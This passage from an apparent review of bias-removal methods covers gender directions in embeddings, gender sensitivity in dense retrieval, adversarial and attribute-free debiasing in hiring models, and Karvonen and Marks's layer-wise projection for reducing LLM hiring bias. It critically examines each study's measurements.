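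An adversary trained on labels that mix grammatical and social gender would push the encoder to hide both. Xiao and Li (2026) tried to separate the two kinds of gender without an adversary in *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts*. They took about 6,000 inanimate nouns in each of Spanish and French, in simple template sentences or sentences from Wikipedia, and computed the difference between the average masculine and feminine vectors. Subtracting this direction removed 93% of the gender gap among such nouns on average, and kept 82% of the gap between the words in occupation pairs such as *actor* and *actriz*.

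These percentages depend on how one measures the gap, and the paper is inconsistent about this. Some passages describe measuring it along the direction just removed, where every word would score zero, but the formula for the nouns refers to a separate direction for social gender. Xiao and Li also examined only each model's final layer. Their method could help researchers debias Spanish embeddings without damaging grammatical information, but they did not test a system built on the embeddings, so the effect on fairness is unknown.

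### Search and hiring

Search engines often score each document by comparing its vector with the query's vector. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models* (Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff, 2026) studied five models that work this way, using 118 queries for which gender should not matter and male, female and neutral versions of each document. Swapping internal values between versions showed which parts of the models caused the scores to differ. The gender signal was already in the input vectors, and a small set of attention components in late layers carried it into the final score.

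Those components also helped match words in the query with words in the document, so removing gender there could make search results less relevant. Chen and colleagues tried adding a gender direction instead. Adding it at the input shrank the score differences with either sign, possibly just by adding noise. Adding it in the late layers shifted scores towards male or female versions, depending on the sign. They did not report whether the search results remained as relevant.

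Removing an attribute does not necessarily make search worse. When Fan and colleagues used LEACE to remove information about a document's source, average performance on legal and news searches did not fall. But source is not a protected attribute, and they did not measure fairness to people.

The hiring experiment by Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys tests adversarial training more directly. Their models were trained on scores biased against women, then tested on how many of the 100 best applicants, ranked by unbiased scores, they selected. With GloVe, the model selected 98% of the men in that group but only 35% of the women. With gradient reversal, it selected 86% of the men and 67% of the women. Averaged over all nine embedding models, the gap between men and women was 54 points without treatment, 31 with the adversary, 16 with names and pronouns removed from the biographies, and 19 with both.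 The group contained about 50 women and 50 men, so one applicant changes either percentage by about two points, and the difference between 16 and 19 means little.

An adversary also needs training data labeled by gender, which an employer may not have. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes*, used people's self-descriptions instead. They took vectors for answers on question-and-answer websites and removed the directions that varied most with the writers' self-descriptions. When the vectors were then used to predict which answers readers would find helpful, removing those directions often reduced bias at least as much as using labels did.

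Large language models can be biased in hiring even when told not to be. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that adding realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture, produced differences of up to 12% in interview rates, in favour of Black and female candidates. Some models also appeared to infer race from a college's name.

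Karvonen and Marks reduced this bias by changing the models' internal vectors at every layer, so that later layers had less chance to rebuild the attribute. For a direction u of length 1 that separates two groups, they replaced each vector v with

v − (v · u − b) u,

where b is halfway between the groups' average projections on u. If those averages are 4 and 6, every vector gets a projection of 5. Ordinary projection would set it to 0, far from what the next layer normally receives, and in early tests this stopped some models from giving valid answers.

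The differences in interview rates fell below 2.5% in every test, and usually below 1%, even though the directions came from a separate set of synthetic examples. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by less than 0.5% for two models and by 1–3.7% for models in the Gemma-3 family. This is good evidence of more equal decisions, but it doesn't show that race and gender are gone from the vectors, because Karvonen and Marks measured the decisions and removed only one direction per attribute at each layer.
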